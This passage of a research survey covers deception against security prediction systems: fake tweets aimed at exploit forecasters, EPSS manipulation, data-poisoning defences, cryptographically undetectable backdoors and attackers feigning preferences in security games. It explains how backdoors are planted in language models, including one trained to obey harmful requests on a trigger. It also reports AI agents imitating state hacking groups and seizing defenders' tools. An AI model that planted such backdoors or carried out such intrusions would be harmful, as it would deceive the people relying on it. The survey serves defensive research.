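| "Word copycat" | The wording and number of tweets about other flaws | Falls towards 30% |
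| "Full copycat" | The wording, and also account statistics such as follower counts | About 20%, with over 300,000 fake tweets |

Copycat attackers choose pairs of vulnerabilities, one exploited and one not, and post tweets until those about both look statistically alike. Random tweets do less harm because they don't systematically make exploited and unexploited vulnerabilities resemble each other.

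Of every 100 flaws the classifier flags, more than 50 are really exploited under the random attack, but only about 20 are under the strongest attack. That is still far better than choosing flaws at random, because the 24 features from outside Twitter continue to work.

An attacker could have bought 15,000 Twitter accounts for less than $300, since a website was selling them at $17 per 1,000 in February 2015. If each account posted 20 to 50 tweets, the attacker could have sent 300,000 to 750,000, more than everyone else had posted about specific flaws in a year. The price doesn't include the work of giving the accounts realistic followers, which the full copycat needs.

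Precision matters, but it is a poor measure of whether the classifier will miss a particular flaw, which is what concerns an attacker who wants defenders to postpone fixing it.

### Attackers can add tweets but not remove them

Sabottke and colleagues base their system's security on the fact that an attacker can add any number of tweets but cannot delete what honest users have posted, including victims' reports of attacks.

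Attackers who can add tweets but not remove other people's can manipulate some features more easily than others. If 30 people tweet about a flaw, an attacker can't bring the count below 30, but can lower the average age of the accounts. The median flaw in the study had 14 tweets. If those came from accounts that were four years old on average, 42 tweets from brand-new accounts would reduce the average age to one year. Added words can also lower a flaw's score if the classifier associates them with unexploited flaws, just as ordinary words lower the score of a spam message.

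A forecaster could avoid this by using only features for which more evidence can never lower a score. But attackers could still raise the scores of harmless flaws and push the dangerous one down the list of repairs.

The researchers' main defence is a list of trusted users. They rank users by the harmonic mean of two shares, which are the share of a user's tweets about flaws that concern exploited ones and the share of all exploited flaws that the user mentions. This mean is high only if both shares are high. A bot that tweets once about every flaw scores 1.3% on the first and 100% on the second, for a harmonic mean of 2.6%. Someone who tweets only about Heartbleed, one of the 77 exploited flaws, scores 100% and 1.3%, which gives the same mean. A user who tweets once about each of 20 flaws, ten of them exploited, gets 21%.

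The resulting list had 4,335 users. A classifier that used only their tweets performed about as well as one that used everyone's. In *Predicting Vulnerability Exploits With Twitter Analytics*, Dumitraș considers such a list a feasible defence against the full copycat. Fake accounts outside the list have no effect, however many there are. But the comparison used data without an attack, and an attacker could get around the list by hijacking a trusted account or by earning a place on it over time with reposts of accurate reports.

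### What EPSS learns from

Attackers have more reason to manipulate exploit forecasts now that many organisations rely on them. GitHub, for example, announced in *Dependabot helps users focus on the most important alerts* (2025) that it had added EPSS scores to its alerts about vulnerable software components.

The inputs have also multiplied. SANS Internet Storm Center counts about 1,400 signals, updated daily. According to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, version 4 added mentions from hundreds of websites and news feeds, and began counting malware activity and detections on individual computers as evidence of exploitation. For version 5, Empirical Security improved the classifier that finds and categorises published exploit code. Outsiders can influence some of this evidence much more easily than the rest:

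| Evidence | What an outsider could do |
|---|---|
| Exploit code in public repositories | Publish code that doesn't work or has no real use |
| Mentions on websites and social media | Post them, although established news sites are harder to influence |
| Lists of exploited flaws, such as the US government's KEV catalogue | Mislead the organisation that maintains the list |
| The flaw's age and the software's vendor | Very little |
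| Observed exploitation attempts | Attack the sensors, or avoid them |

EPSS learns from exploitation attempts, which serve as its labels. FIRST's *The EPSS Model* lists their sources as honeypots, intrusion detection sensors and detection software on individual computers, and specifies that an attempt counts whether or not it succeeds. Someone could therefore raise a flaw's score by sending pointless attacks to honeypots. It is unclear whether this meets the definition of deception. The higher forecast would be correct, because EPSS predicts attempts, but nobody's computers would be in more danger.

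Attackers can also withhold this kind of evidence. An attacker on Twitter can't delete a victim's tweet, but sensors may never detect someone who exploits a flaw against only a few chosen victims. FIRST describes exploitation as bursty, sporadic and sometimes localised, so a period with little or no detected exploitation wouldn't look unusual.

#### Evidence of manipulation

By December 2024 the security company Morphisec had published a test of this weakness. Its researcher artificially increased two signals for one flaw: social media mentions and public exploit code. Kowatek's *Vulnerability Exploit Assessment Tool EPSS Exposed*, a second-hand account, reports that the flaw's predicted probability of exploitation rose from 0.1 to 0.14, moving it from the 41st to the 51st percentile.

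Those numbers don't fit together if 0.1 means 10%. In FIRST's October 2023 comparison, only 2.7% of flaws had a score of 10% or more, so a flaw with that score would be near the 97th percentile. The reported values are probably percentages, in which case the probability rose from 0.1% to 0.14%. An increase that small would hardly change anyone's repair schedule. The test covered only one flaw, so something else may also have contributed to the change. Two new versions of the model have since replaced the one Morphisec tested.

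There appears to be no published case of a real attacker manipulating EPSS in 2025 or 2026. This is weak reassurance, because a burst of fake interest in a flaw looks much like real interest. FIRST tests the model on two months of later data withheld from training, but the test measures overall performance. Attackers tried to exploit 3,852 of the flaws in the October comparison, so missing one more would lower the detection rate by only 0.03 percentage points.

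Retraining provides some protection. If attackers post fake mentions of many flaws and no exploitation follows, the model will learn to give mentions less weight. But it will also give honest mentions less weight, which helps an attacker who wants defenders to receive fewer early warnings.

### Ways to find poisoned training data

#### Testing the effect on trusted data

Defenders can measure what a batch of new data does to the model:

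1. They set aside a collection of cases with labels they trust.
2. They train one model without the new batch and another with it.
3. They compare the two models' errors on the trusted cases.
4. They reject the batch if it adds more errors than honest batches normally do.

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues called this defence Reject On Negative Impact and tested it against their 2008 attacks on SpamBayes. It identified the attack emails filled with dictionary words without rejecting ordinary spam. It failed against emails designed to make the filter block one particular future message, because those emails hardly affected the filter's other decisions.

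The method works only if the harm shows up in the trusted cases. This condition is hard to meet for exploit forecasters because exploited flaws are rare. At the rate in the Twitter study, 1,000 trusted flaws would include about 13 exploited ones, so one more miss would lower the detection rate by almost eight percentage points. An honest batch could easily cause a change that large by chance.

#### Looking for outliers inside the model

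Someone who poisons training data may want to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give a wrong output when an input contains a certain trigger. For example, a malware classifier might work normally except that it labels any file with a particular mark as safe. Testing its accuracy on trusted files wouldn't reveal this, because none of them would have the mark.

The poisoned examples may still stand out inside a neural network. A spectral method takes the network's internal representation h(x) of every training example with a given label, finds the average μ, and finds the direction v in which the representations vary most. It then gives each example a score:

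score(x) = ((h(x) − μ) · v)²

Suppose 950 clean files with the label "harmless" lie around 0 in this direction, mostly between −2 and 2, while 50 poisoned files lie at 10. The average is 0.5, so each poisoned file scores about 90 and most clean files score less than 7. The defender removes the files with the highest scores and trains the model again.

Spectral methods detect backdoors by looking for outliers, which assumes that the network has learned the trigger as a strong and distinctive feature. Tran, Li and Madry found in 2018 that this was often true of image classifiers, and that removing the outliers largely disabled the backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) take the success of spectral methods as a sign that backdoors planted by poisoning data can probably be detected. An outlier test would work less well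 on the Twitter copycats, because they try to make their tweets statistically typical.

#### Checking where data came from

Provenance checks evaluate data by who supplied them, when, and whether the source has been reliable, rather than by their content. Defenders can then exclude unknown sources or wait for independent confirmation. This works if defenders can distinguish the sources of bad data from good sources. The list of 4,335 Twitter users is evidence that a forecaster can ignore most sources without losing much.

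A reputable source can still contain false data, so a check that approves everything from Wikipedia would miss any false text planted there. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a large public collection of training text.

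FIRST records when each piece of information appeared, so it can reconstruct the data available to the model on any past day. An investigator could use such records to check whether a surge of mentions came before any exploit code or attack that might explain it.

#### Spotting coordinated accounts

A fake account may look ordinary on its own, so defenders compare accounts. They look for groups that mention the same flaws at about the same time in similar words, and estimate how often independent users would do so. If two users each picked 20 of the 5,865 flaws at random to tweet about, they would have an average of 20 × 20 / 5,865, or about 0.07, flaws in common. Two accounts with 15 in common probably aren't independent.

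Real people don't choose flaws at random, though. Heartbleed received more than 25,000 tweets, so an overlap on obscure flaws is much stronger evidence than an overlap on famous ones. Honest users also repeat each other. Sabottke and colleagues found that 20 influential tweets shaped most of the discussion of one Linux flaw.

Even simple account checks make an attack harder. Fewer than 1,000 of the 32,000 users mentioned flaws in more than 20 tweets a year, so a limit on such tweets per account would force an attacker to use thousands of accounts. If the attacker used 15,000, nearly a third of all the accounts discussing flaws would be fake. Account statistics also explain why precision stayed near 30% against the copycat that couldn't imitate them and fell to about 20% against the one that could.

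### 250 documents in a training set

Researchers used to assume that larger training sets would make poisoning harder, because an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data. Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They gave the larger models more text, following the usual practice of about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter.

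Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The backdoor worked if the model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 was noticeable. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size tested, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

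The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. If the average document had 1,000 tokens, the training set would contain 260 million documents, and about one in a million would be poisoned. A detector that caught all 250 with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would also flag about 260,000 clean documents, so only about one alarm in 1,000 would be correct.

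Such low precision is less of a problem here than in a mail filter, since a developer can drop 0.1% of the training text without much loss. Missing poisoned documents matters more. To get 250 of them through, an attacker must submit 625 if the filter catches 60% and 25,000 if it catches 99%. An imperfect filter can therefore still multiply the attacker's work, provided the attacker can't predict which documents will pass.

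The researchers found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

The experiments cover only a few simple behaviours, and the researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the later training that makes a language model a safe assistant. In another experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched output from English to German. It is also unclear whether a constant number of examples could poison smaller prediction systems, such as malware classifiers or EPSS.

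### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues consider a more powerful attacker, who trains the model and delivers it to a customer. Their example is a bank that hires an outside company to build a classifier for loan applications, but an organisation that buys a malware classifier is in the same position. The trainer secretly keeps a key and can use it to slightly alter any input so that the classifier gives the opposite answer.

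#### Hidden from testers who can only submit inputs

One of their constructions works with any classifier. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a matching public key. The trainer builds such a check into the classifier:

1. The classifier treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature.
2. If the signature is invalid, as it almost always is, the classifier gives its normal answer.
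3. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the trainer wants.

A customer who tests the classifier by submitting inputs would have to forge a signature to see any difference from the original classifier. The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, exist, as almost all cryptographers believe. A customer who can read the classifier's code might notice the signature check but still could not find an input that triggers it.

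#### Hidden from testers who can see everything

Another construction hides the backdoor from customers who have the training data, every weight and even the random numbers used in training. It applies to a simple kind of network based on random Fourier features, which classifies an input x by the sign of

w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ))

Here the gᵢ and bᵢ are random, and training adjusts only the wᵢ. A dishonest trainer follows the training procedure exactly but chooses gᵢ that contain a secret pattern. Adding the key k to an input shifts every gᵢ·x by roughly a whole number plus one half. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term changes sign, and so does the total. A total of 0.6 becomes about −0.6, and the classifier reverses its answer.

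To detect this, a tester would have to notice that the random numbers follow a pattern in one unknown direction among a great many. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any efficient test for it would also solve a problem called continuous learning with errors, and therefore hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Nobody knows an efficient way to solve these lattice problems, and cryptographers base encryption meant to resist quantum computers on them. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a similar construction for another simple network, based on a different hardness assumption.

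"Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the classifier, so the proof doesn't rule out a test with unlimited time. The proof also assumes that the lattice problems have no fast solution. If that assumption holds, no efficient test can detect the backdoor, including a test of robustness. A classifier with such a backdoor can be indistinguishable from a perfectly robust one even though the trainer can fool it on every input.

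### Replies to the undetectability proof

The most important reply is that someone who can only poison data has much less power than someone who controls training. In an October 2026 preprint, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko considers attackers whose secret rule for triggers can influence the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on those examples installs the rule, then the rule can be learned from examples, and a defender with equally many labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training to get a working copy of it. If no efficient method can learn the rule, training can't install it.

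Kaneko's experiments on four language models are consistent with this. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the input, and both did no better than chance when the secret was cryptographically hard.

This result applies only if the defender has labelled examples of triggers, which are difficult to get before an attack. It concerns reconstructing a rule, which is a different task from discovering that a backdoor exists. The proof also excludes attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs themselves to a secret key.

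A customer who doesn't trust the trainer can demand cryptographic proof that the training was honest. Producing this proof greatly increases the computation needed for training. The proof must also cover the random numbers used, because a trainer can plant a backdoor by tampering with those alone. This approach assumes that the customer knows which training procedure to require, but a customer who hired the trainer for its expertise may not. Empirical Security's *EPSS Models* identifies the company as the one that generates the EPSS scores on FIRST's website, so users of those scores depend on it in a similar way. Nothing suggests that the scores contain a backdoor, but users who receive only scores can't examine the training. They can compare forecasts with later attacks, which would reveal widespread errors but probably not a backdoor that affected only a few vulnerabilities.

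Training the delivered model a little further may not destroy the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a trainer can convert any neural network into a slightly larger one that gives the same answers and doesn't change at all under gradient descent, the standard training method. Their paper leaves open whether the backdoor in the random-feature network can also survive further training.

Anyone who obtains both an original input and its altered version can calculate that backdoor's key, which is the difference between the two. The signature backdoor doesn't have this weakness, because seeing old signatures doesn't help anyone forge a new one.

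Customers can also try to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. They make many copies of an input, add different random noise to each, classify them all and average the answers. Small alterations, including those that activate a backdoor, then have little effect. But the noise has to be larger than the trainer's alteration, and too much noise makes the classifier less accurate on unaltered inputs. This is a serious limitation for malware classifiers, since alterations to malware can be almost any size.

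## Attackers who imitate another type of attacker

Some prediction systems forecast an attacker's next action from past ones. An attacker can mislead such a system by behaving differently while the system is learning. This is a kind of poisoning, but checking where the training data came from would not reveal it, because every recorded attack really happened.

Most research on this problem uses Stackelberg security games. A defender has fewer guards than targets, so she can protect each target only some of the time. She moves first and commits to a probability of protecting each target. The attacker learns these probabilities by watching, but he doesn't know where the guards will be on a particular day. He then attacks the target with the best expected result for him. Kinsey's *An Exploration of Decision Making Models in the Face of Untrusted Data* describes practical uses of these games,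 including security at Los Angeles airport, Coast Guard patrols in US ports, and ranger patrols against poachers in Uganda and Malaysia. In a computer network, the guard might be an analyst who can watch only one server closely at a time.

The best probabilities depend on how much the attacker wants each target, which the defender usually doesn't know. She can find out by trying different probabilities and seeing what he attacks, as long as he attacks what he really wants.

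### Two targets and one guard

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example with one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A and 1 from a successful attack on B. Neither side loses anything if an attack fails.

If the defender protects A with probability a and B with probability 1 − a, the attacker can expect:

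- 3 × (1 − a) from attacking A
- 1 × a from attacking B

These are equal when a = 3/4. An honest attacker chooses A when a is below 3/4 and B when it is above, so the defender can raise A's protection until he switches. If he switches at 3/4, she learns that A is worth three times as much to him as B.

Her best strategy is then to protect A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. The attacker's expected payoff is 3/4 from either target. By the usual convention, he breaks the tie in the defender's favour and attacks A, so she loses 1/4 on average. If she protected A more often, he would attack B, which would be unprotected at least three quarters of the time.

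Now suppose he behaves as if A were worth only 1 to him. He switches to B as soon as A's protection exceeds 1/2, and the defender concludes that he values both targets equally. She settles on protection of 1/2 for each target, and he attacks A.

| Attacker | Protection of A and B | Attacker's result | Defender's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3/4 and 1/4 | 3/4 | −1/4 |
| Feigns equal interest | 1/2 and 1/2 | 3/2 | −1/2 |

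The attacker gives up some payoff by lying while the defender is learning. When she protects A with probability 0.6, he could expect a payoff of 1.2 from attacking A, but to keep up the pretence he has to attack B, where he expects only 0.6. Gan and colleagues leave this loss out because they expect the learning to be short and the resulting strategy to stay in use for a long time. That seems reasonable here, since the lie later earns him an extra 0.75 per round, more than the 0.6 he gave up.

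### The best lie

The main theorem of Gan and colleagues is that an attacker who can feign any preferences has a best lie that leads the defender to her maximin strategy, the one with the best guaranteed result. She can calculate this strategy from her own payoffs alone, so she ends up with the strategy she would have used if she knew nothing about him. Nguyen and Xu (2019) proved the same result in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*.

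In the example, the defender can guarantee that she loses no more than 1/2 by protecting each target half the time. She will never choose a strategy that she expects to do worse, so she must protect the target that the attacker ends up attacking at least half the time. That limits him to 3/2 from A or 1/2 from B, and he gets 3/2 by pretending to value both equally. In larger games, the defender's guaranteed result likewise sets a minimum protection for whichever target he ends up attacking. His best lie reduces the protection of his favourite target to that minimum.

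An attacker who feigns equal interest in A and B makes the game look zero-sum, as if his gain were always the defender's loss. This is always one of his best lies if the maximin strategy gives every target some protection but none complete protection. The defender therefore gains little by ruling out implausible lies, because a purely hostile attacker is plausible. An attacker who really is purely hostile gains nothing by lying.

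Nguyen and Xu give an example with three targets in which lying helps the attacker even more. Against an honest attacker, the defender protects each target with probability 1/3, and he gets 1/3 by attacking the third. After his best lie, she protects them with probabilities 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and he gets 1 from the unguarded third target. He would prefer the first target to be unguarded, since it is worth 2 to him, but no lie can achieve this. The defender loses most at the first target, so she would always see an advantage in moving protection back to it.

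In other simulations, attackers could misrepresent their preferences only slightly or only for some of the targets. The attackers still gained and the defender still lost significantly. The effect grew with the number of targets attackers could lie about, although each additional target added less.

### Can the defender recognise an imitator?

Gan and colleagues claim that the defender cannot distinguish an attacker who consistently imitates another type's preferences from one who really has them. Both make the same choices with the same probability, so by Bayes' rule those choices are not evidence of deception.

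The defender may still know how common deception is. Suppose 80% of attackers prefer target A, the other 20% want both targets equally, and everyone in the larger group imitates the smaller one. All attackers then appear to want both targets equally. A defender who knows these shares can work out that 80% of attackers are lying, even without being able to tell which ones.

The claim depends on three premises: the attacker's behaviour always fits the type he imitates, the defender has no other evidence about him, and he never goes back to acting on his real preferences.

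#### Constant behaviour

To stay consistent, an imitator has to pass up the better target every time. If he attacks A when its protection is 0.6 but B when A's protection is only 0.55, no fixed preferences can explain both choices. This inconsistency is a warning sign of deception, but it could also arise because he made a mistake, the value of the targets changed, or the defender confused two attackers.

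Statistics can help detect imitators if they make such slips more often than genuine attackers. Suppose that A's protection is 0.6, and that genuine attackers, who want both targets equally, attack A by mistake 10% of the time. Imitators do so 20% of the time because they want A more. If an attacker chooses A in five of 20 rounds, an imitator is 2⁵ × (0.8/0.9)¹⁵, or about 5.5, times as likely as a genuine attacker to produce this record. The record would raise the probability of deception from 50% to about 85%.

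Attackers can also vary their behaviour on purpose. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) constructs a sequence of attacks in which the attacker's type and intensity change from round to round. Against this sequence, a defender who relies only on how often each kind of attack has occurred repeatedly chooses badly, and her total shortfall grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Inconsistent behaviour gives the defender something to detect, but a defender who only averages past attacks will miss it.

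#### Outside evidence

In the model, the defender sees only which target the attacker chooses, but real defenders often know more. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes rangers who can patrol one of two conservation areas. How much a poacher wants the animals in the first area depends on black-market prices, which change during the year. When prices are high, he can profit by choosing his targets as if prices were low. He can't change the price, so rangers who learn the current price have evidence about his preferences that doesn't depend on what he does.

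In a computer network, similar evidence might come from what an intruder copies after getting in, or from stolen data that later appear for sale. An attacker can fake some of this too, for example by copying files he doesn't want, but each fake action takes time and increases his risk of being caught.

#### No later switch

An attacker may stop pretending once the defender has committed to a strategy. If his feigned preferences would require him to attack a target he values little, he can do better by switching to one he values more. He has no need to switch in the example with A and B, because an attacker who wanted both equally would also be willing to attack A. Gan and colleagues exclude switching from their model, arguing that it would reveal the manipulation.

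However, the defender learns about the manipulation only after the attack. If she immediately returns to protecting A and B with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, the attacker benefits from the switch only once. This is good enough for a company that suffers hundreds of small frauds, but not for one that could lose its entire customer database in a single attack.

### False flags

Investigators face the same problem when they try to work out who was behind an intrusion. They compare the intruder's tools and methods with those of known groups, assuming that each group has recognisable habits. In a false-flag operation, the intruder imitates another group's habits to mislead investigators.

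*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026) tested whether AI agents could imitate advanced persistent threats (APTs), which are well-resourced hacking groups that often work for a state. The agents used the language model Claude Opus 4.6, with instructions based on the public profiles of five groups in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. The groups included Russia's APT28 and North Korea's Lazarus Group. In 20 experiments, the agents attacked simulated networks that other AI agents were defending. All ten attacks on a business network succeeded, and all ten on a military network failed or reached a stalemate, whichever group the agent was imitating.

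In the ten successful attacks, 55% to 80% of the techniques the agents used appeared in the profile of the group they were imitating. Balassone and colleagues conclude that investigators could plausibly mistake the agents for the real groups. The figures are weak evidence for this. Many groups use the same tools, so a technique that matches one group's profile may match several others. The researchers also scored the agents against the same profiles they had used to write the agents' instructions. A better test would mix evidence from the agents' attacks with evidence from real intrusions by these groups, and ask experienced investigators to identify the culprits.

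In eight of the ten successful attacks, the agents also departed from the profiles they were imitating by taking over Velociraptor, the defenders' own tool for managing computers, and using it to control the network. An investigator who noticed this habit in supposedly unrelated intrusions might suspect that the same AI model was behind them, though this wouldn't reveal who was using the model.

Outside evidence and later switches in behavior can also help expose an attacker who imitates another type. For example, a criminal who imitates a spy still has to collect the money at some point.

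### Making the lie unprofitable

A defender who can remove the benefit of imitation doesn't have to recognise imitators. Gan and colleagues propose that she commit in advance to a policy specifying the protection she will use for each type of attacker she might think she is facing. The attacker knows this policy when choosing which type to imitate.

Suppose the example has only two types of attacker, those to whom A is worth 3 and those to whom it is worth 1. Whenever the defender concludes that A is worth 1, she protects A with probability 0.50 and B with probability 0.49. An attacker who wants both equally now prefers B, where he can expect 0.51. An imitator must also attack B to stay consistent, so he too gets 0.51. He would get 0.75 by being honest, so he has no reason to lie. The defender's loss to him falls from 0.50 to 0.25, but her loss to attackers who really want both targets equally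 rises from 0.50 to 0.51.

Unlike most deception detectors, this defence works even when the attacker knows all about it. Gan and colleagues suggest reducing B's protection by 0.01 whatever type the defender learns, but this would hurt her against an honest attacker to whom A is worth 3. She would protect A with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.24, so he would attack B for a gain of 0.76 instead of A for a gain of 0.75. Her loss would rise from 0.25 to 0.76. She should therefore make the change only when she has learned the type that other attackers want to imitate.

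The change also blocks only one lie. If the attacker can credibly pretend that A is worth 2, the defender will protect A and B with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, and the attacker can expect 3 × 1/3 = 1 from A. That is less than the 3/2 from the original lie, but more than he gets by being honest. A good policy must therefore account for every type he might imitate. Gan and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds the best policy for a finite list of types, and under this policy no type on the list gains by lying.

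#### How good is a policy?

A simple way to judge a policy would be by its result against the worst attacker. That can't separate good policies from bad ones, because no policy does better than the maximin strategy against an attacker who really is purely hostile. Gan and colleagues instead compare the defender's result under the policy with what she would get if the attacker were honest:

efficiency = the lowest value, over all types, of (result under the policy) / (result if that type were honest)

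To calculate efficiency, we first add 1 to the defender's payoffs in the example so that none is negative. Against honest attackers, she then gets 0.75 from the type that prefers A and 0.50 from the type that wants both equally. If she ignores deception, she gets only 0.50 from the type that prefers A, so the efficiency is 0.50 / 0.75, or 67%. With the policy above, the lowest ratio is 0.49 / 0.50, or 98%. This loss of efficiency is one way to measure how much deception there is.

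Gan and colleagues also compared policies in randomly generated games, many of them with 100 types of attacker. When they generated all the types at random, the defender lost very little by ignoring deception. When they always included a purely hostile type for the others to imitate, she lost a lot by ignoring it, while the best policy sometimes did almost as well as if every attacker had been honest. Deception may therefore matter little if the defender can rule out a purely hostile attacker, but this is rarely possible in security.

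They also tested a simpler policy for cases where the defender can't list all the types. When several targets look equally good to the type she has learned, she randomly chooses which of them to make slightly more attractive, favouring those where an attack would hurt her less. An honest attacker doesn't care which one she chooses, but an imitator may have to attack a target he doesn't want. In the example, an attacker who feigned equal interest would have to attack A half the time and B half the time, for an average of 1. He would still lie, but would gain less by it. In the simulations that included a purely hostile type, this policy usually did better than ignoring deception and worse than the best policy.

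In the poacher example, a good policy gets the rangers almost the same result as they would get against an honest poacher. Suppose high and low prices are equally likely. If the poacher were always honest, the rangers' average result would be 0.25. If they ignore his deception, their average result is 0, because he always acts as if prices were low. Gan and colleagues have the rangers make a tiny change to their patrols whenever he acts this way, so that a poacher who behaves consistently with low prices goes to the second area. The poacher then no longer benefits from imitation, and the rangers' average result is 0.2475.

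#### Attackers who make mistakes

These policies rely on the attacker responding to very small differences. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) criticises that assumption in a study of network decoys. Assuming that attackers break ties in the defender's favour overstated her result by about half a point in one network and about 17 points in another. The example with A and B has the same problem. If an honest attacker faces protection of 3/4 and 1/4 and chooses between the targets by tossing a coin, the defender loses 1/2 on average, as much as she loses to the imitator.

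Attackers' mistakes also make imitators harder to detect. Under the policy with 0.50 and 0.49, an attacker who wants both targets equally gains only 0.01 by choosing B, so he might choose A 40% of the time. An imitator could then do the same without looking unusual. He would get 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 0.51, or about 0.91, which is again more than he would get by acting honestly. The policy deters him only if attackers who want both targets equally choose A less than about 24% of the time.

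The defender could make mistakes rarer by protecting A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, since B would then be clearly the better target for an attacker who wants both equally. But she would lose 0.6 to such an attacker instead of 0.51. Under either policy, an imitator who is willing to stop imitating can still attack A once and gain more than the 0.75 he would get by being honest.

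### Repeated attacks

*Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) allows the attacker to lie in some rounds and not in others. The game has a fixed number of rounds, and after each one the defender uses Bayes' rule to update her beliefs about the attacker's type. In the last round he has no reason to lie, because there is no later round in which he could benefit from it.

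They calculated equilibria, in which each side plays its best response to the other, for randomly generated games. Attackers lied most when the defender was quite uncertain about their type at the start, since a defender who is already nearly sure is hard to sway. They lied more when there were more targets and less when the defender had almost enough guards for all of them. In three-round games with five targets, a defender who assumed the attacker was honest suffered a significant loss, while one who expected him to lie lost much less.

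They also proved that in some games with two targets, two types and one guard, there is an equilibrium in which the attacker never lies. The proof assumes that failed attacks leave the attacker worse off, so it doesn't cover the example with A and B. It also assumes that the defender doesn't choose her protection probabilities at random. Still, it shows that lying isn't always worthwhile when the defender knows the attacker might lie.

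Kinsey reports that Nguyen, Butler and Xu (2020) found an exact way to counter imitation in repeated games, but the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of past attacks and future rounds the defender considers. They therefore limited both numbers, and the defender still did significantly better than if she had ignored the deception. Nguyen and Sinha (2022) later studied games of four and eight rounds from the attacker's side and found that the attacker still benefited from deception.

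### One liar among many attackers

Often the defender can't tell whose attacks she is looking at. Rangers who find traps, for example, don't know which poacher set them. Butler, Nguyen and Sinha, in *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games* (2021), study a defender who fits a single model to a whole population of attackers. She knows what the targets are worth to them, but not how carefully they choose. The model describes this with a number λ:

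probability of attacking target i = exp(λ × Uᵢ) / sum of exp(λ × Uⱼ) over all targets j

Uᵢ is an attacker's expected utility from target i. Attackers choose at random when λ is 0, and choose the best target more reliably as λ increases. For example, if two targets have expected utilities of 1.2 and 0.6, attackers with λ = 5 choose the better one about 95% of the time.

One careful attacker can distort the estimate of λ. Suppose the others make 100 attacks, 95 of them on the better target, and he adds 25 attacks on the worse one. The share of attacks on the better target falls to 76%, and the defender estimates λ at about 1.9 instead of 5. She then plans for attackers who are much less careful than they are.

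Butler and colleagues try to undo the distortion. For each possible true value of λ, they calculate the deceptive attacker's best lie. They then find the range of true values that would have led to the defender's estimate. The defender chooses the strategy with the best worst-case result over this range, while also allowing for the deceptive attacker.

They tested the method on more than 200 random games per condition, with 250 honest attacks in each game. It gave the defender a significantly better result than ignoring the deception did, and gave the deceptive attacker a worse one. The advantage was greater when the deceptive attacker carried out a larger share of the attacks.

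However, the test favours the defender in two ways. Her method uses the share of attacks that are deceptive, which would be hard to know in practice. The attacker also assumes that she takes the data at face value, so he doesn't adapt to her method. Butler and colleagues defend this assumption with evidence that people in experiments rarely think many steps ahead. That may be true of poachers, but professional attackers who study a company's defences for months could well anticipate that she would correct for deception.

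### Is learning still worthwhile?

The maximin theorem suggests that learning from an attacker is pointless for a defender who believes what she sees. An older result about sellers who adjust their prices suggested that learning also fails for a more careful player when the other side is fully strategic. But *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) shows that in repeated Stackelberg games, the player who moves first can do better on average by learning, with no restriction on how the other player may behave.

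The attacker's ability to manipulate the data may also be limited. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) studies a game in which the second player knows the first player's learning rule but has a limited budget for manipulation. It proves a lower bound on the losses of any learning rule and finds a simple rule whose losses grow no faster than that bound. In one example, the manipulation partly corrects a bias in the first player's estimate and reduces her losses. This wouldn't count as deception in the sense used here, because it moves the estimate closer to the truth.

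## Measuring the level of deception

Someone who speaks of a "high level of deception" could mean any of five quantities:

- effect, which is how much worse the deception makes the predictions
- cost, which is the least an attacker must spend to succeed
- statistical distance, which is how far deceptive data depart from honest data
- prevalence, which is the share of cases that are deceptive
- loss, which is how much worse off the defender is than with honest evidence

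These can move in opposite directions. When attackers find a better disguise, for example, the effect grows while the statistical distance may shrink.

### Effect

The effect of an attack is usually the fall in the detection rate, at a constant false alarm rate:

effect(s) = detection rate with no attack − detection rate at attack strength s

The strength s might be the number of words a spammer changes or the share of training data a poisoner supplies. The false alarm rate has to stay constant because otherwise a defender could hide the effect by flagging more honest cases. For attacks that make a filter block legitimate mail, the effect is the rise in the false alarm rate.

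A security evaluation curve plots performance against attack strength. *Wild Patterns* (2017) recommends varying the attacker's knowledge as well as the attack strength to compare defences more fairly.

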